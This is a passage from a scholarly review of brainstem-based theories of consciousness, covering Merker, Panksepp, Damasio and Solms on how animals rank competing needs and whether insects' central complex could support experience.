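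Merker's other reply is that doctors often misdiagnose the vegetative state. He gives the example of a patient in a coma who first opens their eyes after a sharp pinch. By the usual criteria, the patient has entered a vegetative state and the response is an unconscious reflex. But the patient might instead be having a first, fleeting experience of pain, and the examination can't distinguish between the two.

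Bedside examinations of unresponsive patients can be misleading. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state five months after a road accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients who gave no visible response to spoken commands. Scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed that 60 of them, about 25%, were following such instructions.

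These studies strongly support Merker's warning about misdiagnosis, but not the claim that a midbrain suffices, because the researchers detected awareness through organised activity in the cortex. The patients could no longer respond, but they kept enough cortex to understand a sentence and form a mental image. The tests would miss the simple consciousness Merker has in mind, since a person could feel pain or see a moving spot without understanding what the researchers wanted. So a negative result can't show that a patient with no working cortex experiences nothing.

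### What absence seizures interrupt

During an absence seizure a person suddenly stares blankly and stops responding, then carries on a few seconds later, often without knowing that anything has happened. Some seizures have almost no symptoms besides this lapse, so Penfield and Jasper thought they offered a unique chance to find the mechanism of consciousness.

Penfield and Jasper had several reasons to look below the cortex for the source of absence seizures. These seizures produce a distinctive electrical pattern, a spike and slow wave about three times a second, and even the first abnormal spike appears in both hemispheres at once. While stimulating their patients' exposed cortex, Penfield and Jasper accidentally set off every other kind of seizure but never saw this complete pattern. But Jasper and a colleague had produced it in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus. A central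 source connected to both hemispheres would explain all these observations.

Later research weakened the inference. Hanneke Meeren and colleagues argued in a 2005 review that absence seizures can start in the cortex and spread so quickly that they seem to begin everywhere at once. Merker accepted the evidence for cortical starting points, but replied that structures below the cortex still take part, and proposed the zona incerta as a candidate. Injecting the drug carbachol there sets off generalised seizures more readily than injecting it anywhere else in the brain. The region also lies next to cells that control vertical movements of the head and eyes, which might explain why some patients' heads drop during a seizure. But these facts show only that the zona incerta could be involved, and a drug-induced seizure may differ from a natural absence seizure.

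Where a seizure starts doesn't reveal which part of the brain consciousness depends on. A discharge that begins in the cortex could remove awareness by disrupting the midbrain, and one that begins in the thalamus could remove it by disrupting the cortex. Patients' behaviour during the seizure is more informative. Some go on moving or even speaking automatically, which implies that parts of their cortex are still working in an organised way. Coenen also noted in his commentary that the midbrain's reticular formation is inhibited during these seizures, as it is in deep sleep, and concluded that its activity is necessary for consciousness. This fits the claim that the midbrain enables awareness but doesn't show that the midbrain is sufficient for it.

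Merker nevertheless called the absence seizures of children with hydranencephaly a "weighty piece of evidence" that the children are conscious. Parents easily recognise these seizures and can tell when they end. One parent described a daughter as "off talking with the angels" during them. Merker reasons that if the seizures interrupt consciousness, these children must have some consciousness to interrupt.

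The parents observe only that the children's responsiveness stops and starts again. A seizure could interrupt a child's smiles and turns of the head even if they were automatic. The argument therefore works only if one already accepts that the children's ordinary responses are conscious.

If typical absence seizures begin in the cortex, as some evidence suggests, a child with hydranencephaly who has them may still have some working cortex, which is the explanation Merker wants to exclude. Or the lapses may be a different kind of seizure that looks similar, in which case he can't assume that they affect consciousness in the same way. Recording the children's brain activity during the lapses would help decide between these explanations. Lapses without any discharge in the surviving cortex would suggest that the brainstem alone can switch a child's responsiveness on and off, but not that the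 child experiences anything while responsive.

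## How Panksepp, Damasio and Solms explain the ranking of needs

In Merker's account, an animal's needs bias the midbrain's choice of places and movements. Jaak Panksepp, Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms start their accounts of brainstem consciousness from the needs themselves. All three treat feeling as the most basic kind of consciousness and think animals have feelings because feelings help them stay alive. They disagree about how one need takes control when several are pressing, and about when the animal begins to feel anything.

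These accounts also have much in common with Merker's. Douglas Watt noted in his commentary that he, Merker, Panksepp and Damasio had independently reached much the same conclusion. Watt wrote that even eating when hungry requires an animal to combine an image of the food, a path to it and a signal that its body is short of energy.

### Panksepp's emotional systems

Panksepp spent nearly five decades mapping emotion in the brains of mammals, according to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026). He concluded that all mammals share at least seven emotional systems below the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

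| System | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, foraging and pursuing goals |
| RAGE | Attacking |
| FEAR | Freezing or fleeing |
| LUST | Mating |
| CARE | Looking after offspring |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Crying and searching after separation |
| PLAY | Rough-and-tumble, mostly in young animals |

Each system has its own inborn behaviour, so an active system creates an urge and narrows what the animal is likely to do.

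Panksepp's main evidence came from passing small electric currents through particular sites in animals' brains. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes his dissertation, in which stimulation made rats attack in two ways. At some sites a rat flew at another rat, and at others it quietly bit a mouse, as a predator would. The rats would work to turn off the current that caused the first kind of attack and to turn on the current that caused the second. Later research linked the quiet attack to the SEEKING system.

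This is better evidence of feeling than the attacks alone, because the rats learned to do something else to start or stop the current. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* reports that stimulating any of the seven systems can act as a reward or a punishment. It also notes that all seven survive when researchers remove the neocortex early in life. Even so, a rat could learn to press a lever without feeling anything, if its brain repeated whatever actions reduced a certain signal.

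In his commentary on Merker's article, Panksepp described a class in which 16 students each watched two adult rats for two hours, one intact and one whose neocortex had been removed at three days old. Twelve students mistook the decorticate rat for the normal one, apparently because the decorticate rats were livelier and the intact ones timid. If all the students had guessed, at least 12 would have been wrong about 4% of the time, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would have occurred about 8% of the time. The exercise was small, but the result is consistent with other evidence that rats' emotional behaviour survives without a neocortex and can even become stronger.

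Panksepp pictured the upper brainstem as three concentric layers. Detectors for needs such as hunger and thirst are at the centre and regulate the emotional systems in the layer around them. The outermost layer selects targets in the surroundings and directs movements. He thought the two inner layers might be enough for some experience, probably without self-awareness.

The scheme explains why different needs lead to different behaviour. Panksepp doesn't explain in his commentary how one system prevails over another, such as when an animal is both hungry and frightened and its brain has to choose between feeding and fleeing.

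### Damasio and the state of the body

*Probing for consciousness in machines* summarises Damasio's theory as a series of levels. The lowest is the "protoself", the brain's representation of the body's current state. When an object in the surroundings affects the animal, it first triggers an emotion, which for Damasio is an unconscious reaction. A feeling follows when the brain represents that reaction. Core consciousness arises when the brain represents the object together with the change it has caused in the protoself. Memory, language and planning then make a more extended consciousness possible.

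Suppose a deer sees a wolf. Its heart speeds up and its muscles tense. These changes are the emotion. The deer feels fear when its brain registers them, and it becomes conscious of the wolf when its brain connects the wolf with the changes in its body.

In 1994 Damasio placed emotional feelings in the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch and body position. Panksepp considered this hypothesis weak and thought that networks below the cortex generate feelings directly. Solms (2019) reports in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* that Damasio later adopted this part of Panksepp's view and moved the source of feeling to the brainstem and the limbic system, a set of deeper structures involved in emotion.

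In the later theory, the protoself produces what Damasio calls "primordial feelings". *The self and conscious experience* describes them as spontaneous feelings that one's living body exists, whether or not it is interacting with anything. The paper argues that theories of this kind don't fully explain how the self depends on experience. Damasio also says that a mind becomes conscious when a self is added to it. But if primordial feelings are already experiences, adding a self can't be what first makes the mind conscious, and if they aren't, it is unclear in what sense they are feelings.

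Josef Parvizi and Damasio also studied brainstem damage in coma patients. Solms cites their work as evidence that the smallest injuries that cause a coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, which monitor the state of the body and sit in the pons, just below the midbrain. The finding fits Damasio's theory because it links consciousness to a region that represents the body. But the region also belongs to the arousal system, so the injury might cause a coma only because it stops the region from keeping the rest of the brain awake.

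As Solms presents Damasio's theory, pleasant and unpleasant feelings register whether an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing are getting better or worse. These feelings give every need a value, but they don't determine which need the animal should act on first. Core consciousness helps a little by connecting objects with their effects on the body, so a pool would matter more to a thirsty animal. The brain still has to compare the need for water with the animal's other needs.

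### Solms: feeling takes over when habit fails

Solms (2021) uses Merker's mechanism to make this comparison. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, he writes that signals about all of a vertebrate's needs converge on the periaqueductal gray. There the selection triangle ranks the needs in relation to the opportunities that the neighbouring colliculus maps. The animal feels the top-ranked need, which guides its voluntary behaviour, and the brain deals with the other needs automatically.

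This ranking depends on opportunity as well as urgency. A lecturer's bladder may fill throughout a long lecture, but the lecturer feels the need to urinate only at the end, when they can leave to do so. If the need becomes urgent enough, they feel it during the lecture. Someone fleeing danger may wet themselves without thinking about it, because fear has taken priority.

Solms changes the triangle slightly. In Merker's version, the result of action selection is one of the three things the midbrain combines, so what the body is doing can affect which need prevails. In Solms's summary, the brain ranks needs against opportunities and then starts a suitable action. His 2019 paper is closer to Merker's version, because it describes perception, action and feeling as coming together in the periaqueductal gray.

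Solms thinks feeling becomes useful when an animal with several needs is in a situation its reflexes and habits can't handle. When a reflex or habit is enough, feeling is unnecessary. An overheated mammal sweats and pants, which usually cools it down, and the brain regulates blood pressure without the person feeling anything. Solms doesn't think that thermostats are conscious, or even that all living things are.

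Like Merker, Solms uses the need for air as his main example, but he is more interested in how the feeling of suffocation guides a search. People can use it to judge how well their current attempt is working. Someone trapped in an unfamiliar burning building can't know which way leads to fresh air. If they turn left and the feeling gets worse, they can go back and try the right before they collapse. Without it, only people who happened to go the correct way would survive.

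### Prediction, confidence and free energy

Solms worked out a mathematical version of this idea with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to Friston's free energy principle, living things survive by keeping themselves within a limited range of states, such as a body temperature close to 37°C. To do this, the brain predicts what its senses, including those inside the body, will register after an action, then compares the prediction with what they actually register.

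Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, use two quantities. The prediction error, *e*, is the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one. Precision, *ω*, is the brain's confidence in the signal, or more exactly 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Free energy, *F*, then has this simplified form:

*F* = ½ × (*ω* × *e*² − log *ω*)

The first term makes an error count for more when the brain is more confident. The second term lowers free energy as confidence rises. Without it, the brain could reduce its free energy to zero by trusting no signal. The table gives the free energy for a large error and a small one, using natural logarithms.

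| Confidence (*ω*) | Free energy with an error of 2 | Free energy with an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 7.31 | −0.19 |

Low confidence works best when predictions keep going badly wrong, and high confidence works best when they are nearly right.

A brain can reduce its free energy in three ways: by acting so that the signals match its prediction, by changing the prediction, or by adjusting its confidence. Changing the prediction isn't an option for vital needs. If a person's brain came to expect a body temperature of 43°C, a fever that high would no longer produce an error, but it would still kill them. When automatic responses reach their limit, the person has to act.

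To choose an action, the brain needs to estimate free energy in advance. Averaging over the errors it expects, and leaving out a constant, gives the expected free energy:

expected *F* = −½ × log *ω*

This falls from 0.69 to −0.69 as confidence rises from 0.25 to 4. Solms and Friston propose that an animal feels rising confidence that its bodily needs will be met as pleasant, and falling confidence as unpleasant. They therefore describe feeling as "felt uncertainty". They link confidence to how strongly brain cells respond to incoming signals. The brainstem's arousal system adjusts this response, so on their account arousal helps select which errors matter, as well as switching the cortex on.

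The formula alone doesn't distinguish good news from bad. A person who is certain they are about to suffocate has plenty of confidence but doesn't feel good. The theory therefore assumes that the body always predicts survival, so suffocation counts as an error however clearly the person sees it coming. The same assumption explains why animals don't avoid surprises by staying in a dark, unchanging room, where they would soon be hungry. But then the body's built-in preferences explain much of why suffocation is unpleasant, and uncertainty explains less than the phrase "felt uncertainty" suggests.

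### Why 8 and 8 do not make 16

Solms thinks it would be fatal for a brain to measure each need and simply add up the results. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal in a burning building that scores 8/10 for both overheating and suffocation. If its brain combined these into a "total need" of 16/20, the animal could lower the total by avoiding the flames and ignoring its need for air, but it would then suffocate.

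Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that 10/10 of either need is fatal and the animal has two options:

| Action | Overheating afterwards | Suffocation afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move away from the flames into thicker smoke | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Go past the flames to an open window | 9 | 4 | 13 |

An animal that minimises the sum of its needs goes into the smoke and dies, while one that tracks each need separately goes to the window.

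A different way of combining needs into a single number could avoid this error. If the brain squared each need before adding them, the smoke would score 104 and the window 97, so the animal would choose the window. Squaring would give the wrong answer in some other cases, but if every fatal outcome had an infinitely bad score, the animal would always avoid one when it could. The example therefore rules out a simple sum, but not every common currency.

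Solms and colleagues accept in a footnote that an animal must eventually compare its possible courses of action by a single quantity, which in their theory is expected free energy. They add that the brain calculates this quantity from a model that keeps the needs separate and ensures that each one is met. So they disagree with defenders of a common currency mostly about how the brain calculates the quantity. The earlier example of an animal choosing between food, water and shelter could use simple sums because none of the animal's needs was close to killing it.

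Solms's précis gives the example of an animal at 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness, which shouldn't add them up to 14/20 of total need and go to sleep. Fear outweighs sleepiness in some situations but not in others, so no fixed weighting of the two would work. This is a good argument for taking context into account, which is also what Merker's triangle is for.

Solms thinks that because the brain must keep its needs in separate categories, they differ in quality as well as amount, and that this may be why thirst feels different from fear. Solms and colleagues compare the difference to that between a person's weight and height. But a medical record also keeps weight and height in separate columns, and nobody thinks the record has feelings. Separate categories might explain why an animal's feelings differ from one another, if it has feelings, but they don't explain why it has them.

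### How these accounts differ from Merker's

| | Merker (2007) | Panksepp | Damasio | Solms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main location | Colliculus and periaqueductal gray | Periaqueductal gray and other tissue near the midline | Brainstem regions that monitor the body | Periaqueductal gray and the arousal system |
| How one need prevails | Selection triangle | Largely left open | Largely left open | Selection triangle, centred on the periaqueductal gray |
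| Role of a spatial world | Part of any experience | Secondary to feeling | Enters when an object affects the body | Shows opportunities for meeting needs |
| Feeling or perception first? | They arise together | Feeling | Feeling of the body | Feeling |

The evidence from comas doesn't settle where the ranking happens. Solms and Friston wrote in 2018 that the smallest injury that can cause a coma is in the periaqueductal gray, but in 2019 Solms placed it in or near the parabrachial nuclei. He adds in the précis that damage to two cubic millimetres of tissue reliably abolishes consciousness. If the critical tissue is in the pons, it lies below where he and Merker both locate the selection triangle.

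Merker and Damasio also differ over whether it matters what a conscious system is made of. Merker holds that the arrangement of the simulation matters and the material doesn't. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's book of the same name, explains that he regards feelings as a hybrid of processes in the nervous system and biochemical processes in the rest of the body. He therefore thinks a theory based only on the nervous system is likely to fail.

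Merker and Solms have a more basic disagreement about whether a subject needs a spatial world. Merker thinks a subject exists only as the point from which a modelled body and world are perceived. Solms thinks the subject consists of feeling and must exist before anything can appear to it. He also believes that an animal has a viewpoint simply because its brain has no direct access to its body or surroundings and must infer their state from its senses. This kind of viewpoint doesn't require a spatial map, so an animal could feel short of air without experiencing a space around it.

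Panksepp argued that feeling came before perception. His evidence was that damage near the brainstem's midline impairs consciousness more than similar damage to the surrounding tissue, which deals with the outside world. He thought this made evolutionary sense because the midline tissue represents the internal organs, which an animal can least do without. But the midline tissue also contributes to arousal, so damage there could remove both feeling and perception even if feeling didn't come first.

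Destroying the colliculus in decorticate rats while sparing the periaqueductal gray could help to separate the accounts. Panksepp and Solms would expect the rats to keep seeking rewards and avoiding punishments. Merker's 2007 account implies that the rats would lose the world map in which their needs take effect. If they still learned as well as before on tasks that didn't require them to locate anything, the map would look less essential to motivation. It might still be essential to experience, which the experiment couldn't measure directly.

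### Do feelings come from the cortex?

Other researchers accept that circuits below the cortex organise emotional behaviour but deny that these circuits produce feelings. Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that a threat can set off defensive reactions without any conscious fear. They think a person feels afraid only when networks that include the prefrontal cortex represent what is happening to that person. A. D. Craig gave a similar role to the insula, an area of cortex that receives signals from the body. On either view, Panksepp's rats could have learned to turn off the current without finding it unpleasant.

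Solms replies that patients who have lost these areas still have feelings. He cites a study by Damasio and colleagues of a patient whose feelings survived the destruction of the insula on both sides. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) also reports that self-awareness survived extensive damage to the insula and to parts of the frontal cortex near the midline.

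This is strong evidence against the claim that feeling requires the insula. It is weaker evidence against LeDoux and Brown, who also emphasise areas on the outer side of the frontal lobes, because the frontal damage was mainly near the midline. Solms and Friston cite an 1868 report on the prefrontal cortex of a man who survived an iron bar passing through his head, but the bar left much of that cortex intact. These patients also had plenty of other cortex, so their cases don't show that the brainstem produces feelings by itself.

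Solms cites other evidence that feeling originates below the cortex. Patients can become severely distressed while surgeons stimulate sites deep in the brain, and they can describe the feeling. In one case, stimulating the substantia nigra brought on a sudden severe depression. Most psychiatric drugs also act on chemical systems that originate in the brainstem, such as serotonin and dopamine. But those systems send fibres throughout the forebrain, and the patients who described their feelings had a working cortex. Solms answers that children and animals without a cortex show similar emotional reactions, but LeDoux could say, much as Behrendt did, that these are reactions without feelings.

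In *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (2012), Solms and Panksepp also argued that all consciousness ultimately derives from the upper brainstem, because small injuries there abolish it while the loss of large areas of cortex doesn't. In 2019 Solms called this pattern a double dissociation, meaning that each of two abilities can be lost while the other survives. But brainstem damage removes every kind of consciousness, so the dependence runs in only one direction. This evidence shows that the brainstem enables consciousness, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that the brainstem is sufficient for it.

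LeDoux wrote in 2012 that "We will never know what an animal feels". Panksepp, in *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, associated this belief with the behaviourist tradition, which kept inner experience out of science. He thought researchers had few ways to learn how feelings evolved except by studying animals' brains. He was right that certainty is too high a standard, since nobody can observe another person's feelings either. But people can report theirs, so inferring a rat's feelings from its brain needs more support.

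The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with Panksepp that anger, fear and similar emotions are distinct kinds built into the brain. She argues that the brain constructs them by using what it has learned to interpret more general feelings, such as being tense or uncomfortable. Panksepp (2007) replied that people use their faces and voices for many purposes, so researchers could argue endlessly about evidence from expressions. He thought the effects of stimulating small, precise sites in mammals' brains were much harder to dispute.

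Those effects show that different sites produce different behaviour, and that animals seek some of it and avoid the rest, but not that a rat's experience comes in seven kinds, because the rat might feel only that something is pleasant or unpleasant. Barrett's view also allows feeling to be basic, and Solms and colleagues list her among the scientists who think it is. The dispute matters more for how the brain ranks needs. If Panksepp is right, ready-made emotional systems compete for control. If Barrett is right, the brain first has to interpret the situation, and part of the competition may be between interpretations. The dispute matters less for hunger and thirst, because the body has separate detectors for them.

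### Does the ranking have to be conscious?

A brain might do everything Solms describes without experiencing anything, and the main objection to Merker's simulation is the same. The philosopher David Chalmers asked why the brain's processing of information doesn't go on "in the dark". Solms agrees that this is a reasonable question about vision, because people can perceive things without being aware of them, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask it about feelings, because nobody can have a feeling without feeling it.

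That is true of anything we would call a feeling, but it doesn't show that Solms's mechanism is one. The mechanism detects errors, ranks them and adjusts the brain's confidence, and we can still ask why these steps don't happen without experience. A referee of Solms and Friston's paper made a related objection, that a theory which explains consciousness by its function can't explain why any function comes with experience. Solms and Friston answered that experience is more closely tied to the function of feeling than to the function of vision. This may be so, but it is close to the conclusion they need to prove.

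Solms also rejects the idea that the brain produces experience as the liver produces bile. As *Bayesian theories of consciousness* reconstructs his argument, brain activity and experience are two appearances of one underlying process, just as lightning and thunder both come from an electrical discharge. But physics explains why a discharge makes both light and sound, and Solms would likewise have to explain why ranking needs is accompanied by experience when regulating blood pressure isn't. His answer is that only ranking needs involves choices in unpredictable situations. From this we can tell where to expect feelings, but not why such choices feel like anything.

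Solms and Friston concede that unconscious signals could conceivably do the same job, if evolution had taken another route. They compare feelings to legs, which people walk on even though animals can move without them. The comparison explains why evolution would keep feelings once they worked. It is less helpful about how feelings arise, because anyone can see how legs make walking possible. If unconscious signals could rank needs equally well, an animal's skill at ranking them is not enough to show that it feels anything.

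More recently, Solms and colleagues offer another reason to think that feeling differs from perception. Swapping one person's experience of red for another's experience of green might not change what they do, but swapping pleasure for pain would soon lead them to make fatal choices. Solms and colleagues admit that this shows only that conscious feelings are subject to constraints that don't apply to purely perceptual experiences. An animal whose brain swapped the signals for "getting better" and "getting worse" would die just as quickly if it felt neither.

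## What another architecture would need: the case of insects

The accounts compared so far all describe the vertebrate brain. But Merker holds that consciousness depends on how certain functions connect, so an animal with a quite different brain might have it too. Insects have no midbrain, and their ancestors separated from those of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. Studying insects therefore helps separate the essential parts of Merker's account from those that only describe vertebrate anatomy.

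### Headless ants and jumping spiders

In 2007 Merker doubted that insects had the central control his account requires. An insect has a brain, but much of its nervous tissue, including most of its motor neurons, lies in ganglia, clusters of nerve cells spread along the body. He described the brain as little more than the front ganglion, which receives signals from the eyes and antennae but doesn't necessarily command the rest. An ant's body can survive without its brain, whereas a vertebrate that loses its brain dies within seconds. When touched in the right way, the ant's body still performs many of the ant's complex behaviours, but they are unrelated to anything at a distance.

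The headless ant shows that the ganglia can produce complicated movements by themselves. But its movements are no longer connected to the things around it, and Merker's selection triangle is meant to provide that connection. The example is therefore compatible with a brain that chooses targets while the ganglia control the legs.

In a commentary on Merker's article, Emmanuel Gilissen described another small arthropod, the jumping spider *Portia*, a genus whose members are about a centimetre long and hunt other spiders. They creep up on their prey and leap when it is close, as a cat does with a bird. If there is no direct path, *Portia* takes a detour, even one that first leads away from the prey and hides it from view. Its eyes have only thousands of light-sensitive cells, compared with more than 150 million in a human retina. It solves problems more slowly than a cat, and its limits are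 apparent in laboratory tasks, but Gilissen thought the detours showed planning.

Merker replied that unrelated animals often evolve similar solutions to similar problems, so it would be unsafe to look for consciousness only among our own relatives. Vertebrate anatomy would be little help outside the vertebrates, so he suggested looking first for an interface between target selection, action selection and motivation that was "in command of orienting", and then examining its format. *Portia*'s detours show that the spider keeps pursuing a target it can't see, but they don't show that it has such an interface, where hunger, choice of prey and choice of route influence one another in one place.

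### Five conditions

Merker doesn't list what the interface and its format must be like, but his article and his replies to the commentators allow a reconstruction. An architecture that fits his account should meet five conditions:

1. Needs that differ in kind compete for limited behaviour. Merker's argument starts from this competition, and he stresses that the needs differ in kind as well as urgency.
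2. Targets, actions and needs each have their own changing state. He says that each of the three choices can be defined without the others, and he treats each as a space with many dimensions.
3. The three constrain one another in one shared space in real time. Separate choices would forfeit the savings, and so would a joint choice that came too late.
4. That space places a body in a stabilised world around an ego-center. This is the format of Merker's reality simulation.
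5. The result steers orienting as a final bias above lower control layers. In his replies, Merker says that the triangle adds to the control of behaviour and doesn't replace simpler mechanisms.

The last condition reconciles central control with the ant's capable ganglia. The roboticist Rodney Brooks designed robots with layers of simple behaviours that could run without a central controller. Merker notes that Brooks's principles included "little sensor fusion" and "no central models", and that the reality simulation violates both. But Merker argued that an animal could keep the advantages of layers if the central model sat at the top and nudged the layers below. His account therefore allows an insect to have a selection triangle even if its ganglia can produce walking on their own.

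None of the five conditions specifies a midbrain, a cortex or a minimum number of neurons. Only one, that the animal represents its body in a stabilised world, is meant to explain experience. The other four describe a choice and its effect on behaviour. An animal that met all five would be conscious only if Merker is right that this structure is conscious in itself.

### Barron and Klein's analogy

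In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that the insect brain does the same job as the vertebrate midbrain, and they summarised and extended the argument in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016). Like Merker, they hold that the midbrain is enough for a basic capacity for experience, because it models the moving animal in its surroundings and weights the model by the animal's needs. They argue that the insect brain does this too, so insects have the same capacity. As *The search for invertebrate consciousness* points out, this is an argument from analogy, but a specific theory of consciousness supports it.

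The analogy matches functions, since the two kinds of brain look nothing alike:

| Function | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Registering the body's needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory cells |
| Learning what things are worth | Several parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
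| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

The central complex is a group of connected structures in the middle of the insect brain. The mushroom bodies, one on each side, store what the insect has learned. The protocerebrum is the large region that connects them, and sensory information passes through it on the way to the motor system.

Crustaceans and arachnids have structures related to the central complex, so it probably evolved before these groups separated from insects. Merker could therefore look for the selection triangle in the related structure in *Portia*. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth have proposed that the central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia derive from a common ancestor. If so, part of the resemblance is inherited. But Klein and Barron liken the central complex to the colliculus, not the basal ganglia.

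A honey bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million in a mouse's and 86 billion in a human's. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who think most vertebrates have experiences, hesitated to say the same of insects because their brains are so small. Klein and Barron answer that the number of neurons matters only if it affects how the brain is organised. The human nucleus accumbens, which helps process rewards, is larger than a whole bee brain, yet a bee does a similar job with a few widely branching cells.

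Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, agreed. He compared consciousness to the copying of DNA, which works the same way whether a strand has a few units or millions. The comparison illustrates his view but doesn't support it, because biologists know how DNA is copied, while nobody knows whether consciousness also works the same way at any scale.

### A compass that steers

The best evidence for the analogy concerns navigation. To hold a course, an insect must correct for its own turns, as a vertebrate does, and for gusts that can turn its light body.

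In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from the central complex of fruit flies walking on a ball inside a visual display. As a fly turned, a patch of activity moved around a ring of cells like the needle of a compass. When the display went dark, the patch kept following the fly's turns, guided by signals about the fly's own movement. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, add that a fly's brain uses a copy of its own turning command to predict how the scene will shift, and subtracts the predicted shift from the visual input. Merker's simulation makes the same kind of correction.

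Later work connected the compass to steering. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues identified cells in the central complex that signal the direction the fly is trying to go, whichever way it is facing. Other cells compare this goal with the fly's current heading and signal a turn. If the goal is at 90° and the fly is heading towards 60°, for example, it needs to turn 30° to the right. When the researchers activated the goal cells in a chosen pattern, the flies turned to a matching direction and kept to it.

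This experiment shows that a central signal combining a goal with the body's heading can steer an insect. Most of the vertebrate experiments lacked evidence of this combination because they rarely varied the animal's heading. But a goal direction needn't represent an object, and a compass contains much less than Merker's modelled world. It doesn't represent a flower and a spider at different distances, or a body that might fit between them.

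### Hunger and the worm that cannot look for food

Klein and Barron use hunger to distinguish insects from simpler animals. A starving nematode worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, moves more and disperses at random. Hungry ants and bees, like hungry rodents, return to places where they have found food before, even if none is there now.

The worm has a centralised nervous system that combines information about heat, touch, chemicals and its own condition, and it can learn. But it has no senses that locate things at a distance, so it can't relate its hunger to a place. Klein and Barron conclude that it probably has no experience. So a central place where signals meet isn't enough for experience on their account or on Merker's.

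In insects, hunger also changes how attractive things are. The 2025 paper describes cells in flies that adjust the output of the mushroom bodies according to whether the fly has eaten, so a smell associated with food attracts the fly only when it is hungry. This output influences whether the fly turns towards or away from an object that the central complex has located. This links hunger, a target and a turn, much as in the triangle. But the link could work like a gate that opens when the fly is hungry, which wouldn't require the fly's brain to compare hunger with thirst or consider how far it would have to turn.

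### The wasp's sting

Klein and Barron's main evidence against the decentralised view comes from the jewel wasp, which stings a cockroach in the brain and turns it into a compliant food supply for the wasp's larva. They argue that the brain must control the ganglia if a small, chemically specific injury near the central complex can remove an insect's control over its own behaviour.

*Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* provides evidence that a cockroach's ganglia rely on the brain to start a walk, even though they can produce the leg movements. Researchers recorded from the central complex of cockroaches while infusing venom into the brain. Activity in the central complex fell, the cells that carry signals down to the walking circuits became less active, and the cockroaches moved less.

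A natural sting is less precise than the argument suggests. Libersat and Gal report in *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts* that the wasp also injects the subesophageal ganglion, which they count as another part of the cockroach's brain. Even an injection confined to the central complex would show only that this region helps start movement. An insect with a damaged selection triangle should still be able to walk but choose badly, for example by crossing open ground for food when it is hardly hungry and shelter is beside it.

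### How insects trade off needs

Some often-cited evidence of competing needs in insects is weak. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* picks out one example from a review by Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, in which fruit flies that have been unable to mate seek out alcohol, although it shortens their lives. A fly can do this without weighing one need against another, because it has no way of knowing how long it will live.

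Bumblebees provide a better example. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between feeders heated to 55°C with a 40% sugar solution and unheated feeders with a 10% to 40% solution. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds were equally sweet, but used them more often as the unheated ones became less sweet. They decided using what they had learned about the colours marking the feeders, so the comparison took place in the brain and wasn't just a reflex to heat.

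This is good evidence that a bee can trade off a harm against a benefit. But the researchers varied the reward, not the bees' hunger. They also didn't vary how hard the feeders were to reach, so the results don't show whether distance and heading enter the same comparison.

Sherry Cheriyamkunnel and colleagues varied the needs of male fruit flies in a 2021 study. Males deprived of both food and mates fed before they courted, but this preference changed with the food's quality and the flies' condition. The researchers traced the choice to tyramine, a chemical messenger whose level depends on how well fed the fly is. Tyramine inhibits cells that promote feeding and activates cells that promote courtship. The presence of nutritious food has the opposite effect on both groups of cells.

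Here two different needs compete, and what is available affects which one wins. The mechanism looks simpler than Merker's. The activity of two groups of cells rises and falls in opposition, which doesn't require a map, a model of the body or a shared scale for everything the fly might want. The central complex might then combine the winning need with a direction. An animal built like this could behave sensibly while ranking its needs in one place and choosing its direction in another.

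### One interface or several?

Other findings raise the possibility that insects divide the work among brain regions. A review by Perry (2017) reports signs of attention in almost every part of the insect brain that processes or learns about visual stimuli, including the central complex and the mushroom bodies. An insect may also have to scan a scene bit by bit because its brain is too small to search all of it at once. The choice of a target might then emerge from many regions over a short period. Such a division alone doesn't distinguish insects from vertebrates, since several regions also share target selection in monkeys.

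Shelley Adamo, who doubts that insects feel pain, objects more directly that the mushroom bodies and the central complex process signals about injury largely in parallel, with little evidence that a network brings them together. In humans, pain involves an integrated network that also draws on memory, emotion and self-awareness. The bumblebees' behavior shows that signals about harm and reward must meet somewhere, but not necessarily in a single spatial model.

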